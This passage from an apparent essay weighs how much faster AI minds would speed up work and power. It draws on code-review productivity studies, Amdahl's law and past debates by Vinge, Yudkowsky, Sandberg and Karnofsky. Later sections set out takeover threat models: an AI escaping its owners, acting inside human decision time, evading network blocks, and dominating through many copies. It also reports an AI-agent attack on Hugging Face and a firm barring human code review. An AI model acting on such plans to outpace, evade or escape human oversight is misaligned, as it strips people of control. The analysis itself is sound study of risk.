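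The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI itself. Two other statistical methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither firmly distinguishable from zero, but these methods probably understate a gain that grows with use. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not raise their numbers by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

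The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to get from first human review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same developers. Across the company, changes also took longer from start to finish than before, although they were also larger. Amdahl's law is about how long a project takes, so doubling the number of changes doesn't amount to the twofold speedup it describes.

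According to He and colleagues, the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers, not by getting them to review faster. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there was no sudden drop in quality. Problems that build up slowly, such as code that nobody understands, would not appear in that figure. Other firms have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instruction to its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

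This company was close to an ideal place for AI to help, because it put no limit on developers' spending on the tools and much of its code was new. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could have been chance. He and his colleagues compare the slow arrival of the gains with the history of office computers, the same precedent More had used.

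### From written code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the gains into later stages of the work. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had just adopted an AI tool with similar developers who had been equally active in the same week a year earlier. The table adds up the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

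| Measure of output | Multiple of its level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code and published 30% more software. The first number exaggerates the gain because AI tools tend to write longer code than people do. Commits rose by 180%, and the gap between that increase and the smaller one in releases is better evidence of a bottleneck. Releases also come some time after the code is written, so some of the gain may not have appeared within the 30 weeks that Demirer and colleagues followed. The agents that work alone could not publish releases.

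Developers may also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by about 23%. Agents that work alongside a developer raised commits by 109%, so a busy period could explain only part of the gain.

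They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If it is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and having more of one is of limited use without the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. At that value, if people put no more effort into the next stage, an unlimited supply of code raises that stage's output by a factor of at most

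(1 ÷ (1 − θ))^(1/3)

Here θ is the percentage by which the stage's output initially rises when the supply of code rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5, output can rise by at most 26%. Even if θ is 0.9, output can only slightly more than double, whereas Amdahl's law would allow a tenfold gain with *p* at 0.9. The limits differ because under Amdahl's law people can spend the time they save on writing on the slow stages, while in the model reviewers work the same number of hours however much code arrives. Real companies are probably somewhere in between, since the reviewers that He and colleagues studied took on twice as many pull requests but commented on a smaller share of them.

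Software still needs users after it is released. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose from the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. A fast mind would need other people's money and cooperation, More had written, and that includes the cooperation of customers.

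Some of these delays may be temporary. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer expects AI to help with processes, such as approvals, that do not depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Other bottlenecks are technical tasks that AI still does badly, so people have to step in.

Anthropic has described a similar gap in its own work. It says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, but that it has seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. Both can be true, because the share of code an AI writes is not the same as *p*. If writing code takes up 30% of the work and Claude does 80% of that instantly, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of only 1.3. The 30% is a rough figure for ordinary software, not for AI research, and the other claims are the company's own account of itself.

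### Waiting for people and waiting for things

The tools in these studies are not human-equivalent minds, and they are nowhere near a million times faster than people. But the difference in speed has a limited effect when writing code is only part of a project. If it is 30% of the work, a tool that writes code ten times faster than a person makes the whole project 1.37 times faster, and a tool with unlimited speed makes it 1.43 times faster. Studies of existing tools can therefore measure most of the gain from faster coding alone.

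The first difference matters much more. The code was mostly waiting for other people to review it, and a tool that only writes code cannot shorten that wait. A human-equivalent mind could do the review too, so review would speed up along with the rest of its thinking. These studies therefore support More's claim that fast minds would need the cooperation of slower ones, but only where people insist on staying involved. The company that He and colleagues studied had begun to stop insisting on this within a year, with tools much less capable than a person.

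The studies provide little information about experiments. A computer can run a program thousands of times in an afternoon, but a patient's liver takes just as long to respond whoever runs the trial. Removing people from a drug programme would save the time they spend on decisions and paperwork, but most of the eight years of waiting in the earlier example would remain.

### How long the physical work would take

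Epoch AI argues that people debating advanced AI have neglected these delays. Its essay divides a common forecast into two parts. In the first, companies automate AI research and AI systems rapidly become far more capable, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. In the second, enough of these systems invent molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a couple of years. The second part assumes that a shortage of very capable workers is the main obstacle to such technologies. Epoch AI says almost nobody has checked this assumption for any particular technology, though it does not reject it.

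Economists have estimated how advanced AI would affect economic growth, but those estimates don't show when a specific machine would exist. Others point out that living things can multiply very quickly. A fruit fly population, for example, can double in days. Epoch AI accepts this as evidence that physical growth can be fast, but thinks it is little evidence of how fast AI could make anything grow.

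It recommends instead that people work through the engineering of one technology at a time. One question it proposes is how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive with an army of AIs that matched human abilities and worked at human speed, and how that would change if they worked a hundred times faster. The difference between the two answers would be the value of speed alone.

The exercise could be informative even for people who expect much cleverer machines. If a billion AIs as capable as the best human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, cleverer ones could too. If they probably could not, people would at least know that their disagreement was about what greater intelligence adds.

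Epoch AI's examples of successful forecasts also show how long it can take to build what was forecast. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, and a rocket first reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years before they worked as he had proposed. Epoch AI admits that it chose favourable cases. Engineers also spent part of those years solving many problems rather than waiting, and they were short of money for much of the time. A fast mind would have solved the problems sooner, but it would still have needed someone to pay for the rockets and test sites.

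Damon Binder's study of energy production after AI can do all human work is the closest thing to a worked answer that Epoch AI cites. He designed a simple solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and found that it might double in size in a matter of weeks. If each doubling took three weeks, the system would grow a thousandfold in about seven months. To a mind running a thousand times faster than a human, a single doubling would seem to last 58 years, so it would spend most of its time waiting. People would see more industrial growth in those seven months than in the whole twentieth century. But Binder's calculation starts with plenty of robots already at work, and ordinary factories would have to build the first ones.

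## From faster work to power over humanity

Factories that double every few weeks would make their owners rich, but not necessarily powerful. A fast mind, or the people who own one, could turn extra work into power in three ways. They could build a technical lead before anyone copies their technology. They could finish acting while their opponents are still deciding what to do. Or they could gain power without a fight, by doing so much of the world's work that everyone else comes to depend on them.

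### A lead of a few weeks

In January 1999, members of the Extropians list argued about the technical lead in a thread called *Major Technologies*. Yudkowsky had called Drexler's active shields "a pipe dream" because military nanotechnology would defeat them every time. Billy Brown (1999) replied by describing how one side might win outright. If engineers automated design well before anyone built the first assembler, a library of finished plans would be waiting for the first machine able to carry them out, as Drexler had foreseen. The machine's owners could then become the dominant military power with a head start of only a few weeks.

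Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher on the list, asked what assumptions this rested on. Brown replied with a timetable in which the group would spend its first days making fabrication equipment, then build supercomputers and conventional weapons. The weapons would guard its borders while the computers ran engineering AIs. Brown expected battlefield robots to be easier to program than assemblers, so the group would not run short of soldiers. Within weeks it would have more hardware than the old military powers, and any second group would be growing in the same way but well behind.

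How much those weeks are worth depends on how steep the curve is. If both groups double their capability at the same steady rate, then

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Advantage from a three-week lead |
|---|---|
| Two years | 1.02 times |
| Three months | 1.2 times |
| One week | 8 times |
| One day | 2.1 million times |

At the pace of Moore's law, a three-week lead makes the leader about 2% faster than the follower. Even on the steeper exponential curves, the ratio of their speeds stays constant. It grows only if growth is faster than exponential, as in Yudkowsky's doubling series. In the smooth version of that series, a leader with a three-week head start is twice as fast as the follower when the leader is three weeks from infinite speed, and 22 times as fast when it is one day away.

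Brown had something like this in mind. Two days later he wrote that the leader would use its new supercomputers to design better ones, so its computers would improve faster than anyone else's until they reached the limits of what is possible. He listed four assumptions: automated engineering is very easy, nanotechnology is manageable to design, computers are very fast, and assemblers are for some reason very hard to build. But he did not think the scenario could happen, because these assumptions contradict each other. Building computers fast enough to design advanced nanotechnology would require simpler nanotechnology, so assemblers could not stay out of reach while the designs accumulated. Brown thought it more likely that automated engineering and nanotechnology would develop together.

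Another list member argued in *Major tech/now and tomorrow* (1999) that the scenario had already happened between 1940 and 1990, when the United States led the world in computing and put its technology into weapons. This example seems to count more against Brown than for him, because the Soviet Union remained a military rival for most of that period. Brown answered that the United States had lacked automated engineering, which would turn a sudden increase in computing power directly into better designs.

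### Investors, leaks and limits

Sandberg doubted that the leader would behave as Brown expected. Difficult research needs funding, and investors would want the group to spend much of its new capacity on products. A second group would follow fairly soon, helped by knowing that the advance was possible and by watching the first. He asked whether the board of 3M would decide to take over the world "in a literal and very military sense", and what would happen if somebody there disliked the idea and leaked the assembler. If rapid improvement soon ran into physical limits, the others would catch up. In the three-week example, the follower would draw level three weeks after the leader stopped improving.

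Yudkowsky replied that he expected the discoverers to naively publish their results rather than seek a monopoly, and that someone else would then try to monopolise the technology. Sandberg pointed out that it is hard to monopolise something other people may have downloaded, citing the Church of Scientology's pursuit of leaked documents around the internet. This objection is stronger for a fast mind than for an assembler, because a mind that runs on a computer is already a file, though a thief would still need hardware fast enough to run it.

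### Four conditions for dominance

Sandberg had set out the general problem the year before, in his comment on Vinge's essay. Some people thought that superintelligent AI, nanotechnology or nuclear weapons could be a "dominant technology", one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. He wrote that such a technology would have to meet four conditions. No other technology could stop it, including simple measures such as hiding and infiltration. Its owner would have to be far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing a rival, able to detect attempts to do so, and clearly willing to use it, even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally.

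Nuclear weapons failed this test. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later, using a design that spies had copied from the American one. Sandberg noted that the United States could not enforce worldwide control over the bomb's development. In 1946 it had only about nine bombs, mostly because plutonium production was slow. Faster physicists might have designed better reactors, but someone would still have had to build and run them.

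A mind whose only advantage is speed would struggle to meet the condition that nothing can stop it. It runs on machines that need electricity, in buildings that people can enter. Thinking faster would help it foresee an attack on those buildings, but it could not repel one unless it also controlled guards or weapons. People can also hide from it in rooms without cameras, since no amount of thinking would reveal what is inside.

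Speed is more useful for getting ahead. Sandberg argued that a small group could hardly outpace everyone in every field, because it would lack specialists in most fields and would have to grow to hire them. A fast mind could train itself instead. If each specialty takes ten years to learn, a mind with a speed factor of 1,000 could learn a hundred of them in one clock year. This seriously weakens Sandberg's argument, at least for knowledge that a mind can get from books. But preventing others from catching up is different from staying ahead, because it means taking away their chips, sabotaging their laboratories or persuading a government to forbid their work.

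Speed helps most with the condition about detection. A mind running a thousand times faster than a person could read 720,000 pages a day at thirty pages per subjective hour. It might notice a rival's orders for chips or electricity among millions of other records, but it would miss a project that left no records it could access.

Speed does not affect whether the owner would use the technology to dominate others. The United States did not go to war to stop the Soviet Union from building a nuclear bomb, although some prominent people urged it to threaten war. Yudkowsky expects somebody to try, which is reasonable given how many groups might get the chance, but whoever tries must also be the one with the lead. If the mind escapes its owners, as Vinge's prisoner planned to, whether it tries to dominate depends on what it wants.

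Much also depends on how quickly the technology spreads. Sandberg reasoned that if change builds on itself and outpaces the spread of knowledge, the differences between groups will grow. He also saw forces that could narrow them. In the 1980s, when mostly rich people had mobile phones, Swedes called the device the "yuppie's teddy bear", but by 1998 a sizeable share of the population had one. New technologies seemed to be spreading faster than old ones had. Advanced groups would also gain by trading with less advanced ones, since each could specialise. But even if a technology spread through society in one year, a mind at *s* = 1,000 would have had a thousand subjective years to invent the technologies that came next. The forces Sandberg described could still keep the gap small if rivals had fast minds too, or if the newer technologies had to wait for factories.

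### Acting inside the opponent's decision time

The American fighter pilot John Boyd taught that a combatant who observes, decides and acts faster than an opponent can leave that opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists. His pilots had an advantage of perhaps seconds, and a mind running much faster than a human's would have a much larger one.

| Time on the clock | *s* = 50 | *s* = 1,000 | *s* = 1,000,000 |
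|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour, about the flight time of an intercontinental missile | 25 hours | 21 days | 57 years |
| One day of deliberation | 50 days | 2.7 years | about 2,700 years |
| Nine days | 1.2 years | 25 years | about 25,000 years |

The nine days run from 11 July 2026, when a three-day attack on the AI platform Hugging Face began, to 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

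The table shows how long the mind can think before people respond, but it must also get something done. If it starts planning only when the clock starts, it succeeds if

(planning time ÷ *s*) + time for physical action < human response time

Suppose a plan takes ten subjective years to work out and twelve hours to carry out, and people take a day to respond. The mind must then run at least 7,300 times faster than a human one. If carrying out the plan takes two days, no speed is high enough. But a mind that could plan in secret beforehand would not need to be fast. Human attackers have often spent months preparing a surprise against an opponent who had hours to react. Speed matters more after the first move, when the plan goes wrong and the attacker has to think of another.

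In *Military applications of SI* (2001), a contributor to the singularitarian list SL4 argued that physical and mechanical limits constrain military hardware much more than computing does. The contributor was replying to a suggestion that computers a thousand or a million times more powerful would obviously matter in war. According to the post, the fastest American systems then in testing for telling many targets apart typically used processors from the MIPS R2000, R3000 or Motorola 68000 families. Chipmakers had introduced all of these by the end of the 1980s.

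Computer networks have few mechanical parts to slow them down. In a 2008 essay quoted by Gizmodo, Vinge cited the Slammer worm as one reason a transformation might take only hours. Slammer was a small program that spread across the internet in January 2003. The number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm reached most of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, before people could have met to decide on a response.

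Slammer did not think, so it is evidence about the speed of networks rather than about fast minds. Administrators got it under control within hours by blocking the channel it used, and the worm could not switch to another. A human-equivalent mind could look for another channel, and at *s* = 1,000 it would have more than a month of thinking time for every hour the administrators took. But they could also disconnect the machines, which works even against a clever attacker if people know which ones to disconnect.

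Opponents can respond faster by deciding in advance what to do. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, and a data centre could cut its outside connections in the same way. This allows a response within a fraction of a second, but only to attacks that somebody foresaw. Sandberg wanted people to work out which countermeasures work against which weapons, and objected to dismissing a countermeasure because it failed against a different weapon. He wrote that an active shield won't stop a nuclear explosion, but that a nuclear weapon is useless to someone who doesn't know where to aim it.

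### Hard and soft takeoffs

In the 1998 debate preserved by Finney and colleagues, Vinge sorted possible Singularities into "hard" and "soft" takeoffs. If forced to bet, he would have chosen a "very hard" one that grew out of large numbers of small networked devices. Vinge (2005) defined the terms more exactly in slides for a talk at the Accelerating Change conference. A soft takeoff takes years, and people might not agree on when it began or ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than a hundred hours and gives no obvious warning.

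He found many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff and few about a hard one, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake. He thought a hard takeoff might happen as "the chaotic climax of a military arms race", an innocent experiment or a successful product launch. To improve the chances of a soft takeoff, he favoured tools that make people more intelligent. These could help researchers keep up as events came close to getting out of control, though he admitted they might not slow anything down.

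A hundred hours is 11 years of thought at *s* = 1,000 and seven months at *s* = 50. Either might be enough time for important discoveries, but chip factories and laboratories would get almost nothing done in a hundred hours. With a three-month manufacturing delay and slowly rising difficulty, Yudkowsky's chip designers took about seven years to become a thousand times faster than people, which is a soft takeoff by Vinge's definition. A hard takeoff requires a mind that starts out very fast, as Vinge expected, or that finds large improvements in its own software.

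Brown was less comfortable with the middle of the range, a "danger zone" in which technology changes too fast for institutions to adapt but too slowly for its inventor to solve every problem alone. He thought governments in this zone would probably panic and use nanotechnology disastrously. Yudkowsky had suggested the idea by reversing two of Brown's scenarios. He thought a group that suddenly became all-powerful could take over "without much fuss", while primitive nanotechnology, which he expected to come first, would lead to wars with half-finished weapons. Sandberg estimated that society needs five years, or perhaps ten, to adapt. If he was right, a seven-year takeoff is soft in Vinge's sense but still somewhere near the edge of Brown's danger zone.

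### Getting rich

A fast mind might gain power just by selling its work. One that runs around the clock at *s* = 1,000 does as much work as 4,200 people with forty-hour weeks. At $100,000 a year for each person's work, it would earn $420 million a year. At *s* = 1,000,000 it would earn $420 billion, roughly the annual output of Denmark but less than half a percent of the world's. These figures assume that the mind can find enough customers and that so much extra work does not drive down the price.

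Growth could eventually make up the difference. If a group started with a thousandth of the world's output and grew by 50% a year, while the rest of the economy grew by 3%, it would match the rest in about 18 years. Competitors and governments would have far longer to respond than in Brown's scenario, and could copy, tax or nationalise the technology. The group would also need the cooperation that Max More thought fast minds needed, since it would sell to slower people and buy land and machinery from them.

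In the 1998 debate, Finney thought laboratories might produce ideas much faster than society could absorb them. He imagined a "social shear", with some people pushing ahead as fast as they could, others hanging back, and others trying to hold society together. Hanson replied that economic growth had long been like this, because there had always been more ideas than anyone could carry out.

More recently, AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argued that the most aggressive users, rather than cautious ones, will determine how quickly AI spreads. It cites the chatbot Grok, which millions of people kept treating as an authority on facts after its company briefly withdrew it and then restored it. This is good evidence that some people will hand over decisions early. A bank or an army that does so may gain an advantage, and its rivals must then follow or fall behind. The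 AI would gain influence because its users were competing with each other, even if it never sought any.

### Slower minds and more of them

Some later writers still argue from the speed of transistors, as Yudkowsky and Soares do for their claim of a 10,000-fold speed advantage. *The Problem* predicts that AI will drastically outperform people in speed once it can do everything the smartest humans can. Other prominent versions of the argument assume a much smaller speed advantage and compensate with a large number of AIs.

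Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published his version of the argument in 2022 as *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. His argument does not require the copies to think faster than people. He wrote that something with human-like skills and a population "in the same ballpark" as humanity's would be "a civilization-level problem" if it wanted to disempower us.

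Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used both advantages in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of copies that each absorb information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed, and called them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". That essay was mostly about benefits, but Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he warned that such a country might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. He asked readers to picture 50 million geniuses who could take ten mental actions for every one of ours.

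*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes 300,000 copies of an AI researcher that think about 50 times faster than people, so they experience about a year every week. Despite their numbers, they speed up progress in AI algorithms only about 50-fold, because they don't have enough computing power for their experiments.

| Version | Copies | Speed factor | Copies × speed |
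|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge's prisoner (1993) | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 million |
| Karnofsky (2022) | several hundred million | about 1 | several hundred million |
| Amodei (2024) | millions | 10 to 100 | tens of millions or more |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | 300,000 | 50 | 15 million |
| Amodei (2026) | 50 million | 10 | 500 million |

All the later versions involve more total thinking than Vinge's, but each mind is at least 10,000 times slower than his prisoner. The minds would therefore have more economic weight but a smaller advantage in response time. At *s* = 50, a mind gets 50 days to think for each day that humans deliberate, which is a large advantage in a negotiation or a cyberattack but far less than the thousands of years Vinge's prisoner would get.

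Large numbers of copies would bring difficulties that a single fast mind would not. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a critique of Karnofsky's essay, doubts that people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or that many industries could use them. The critic still finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible and does not think it depends on having so many copies.
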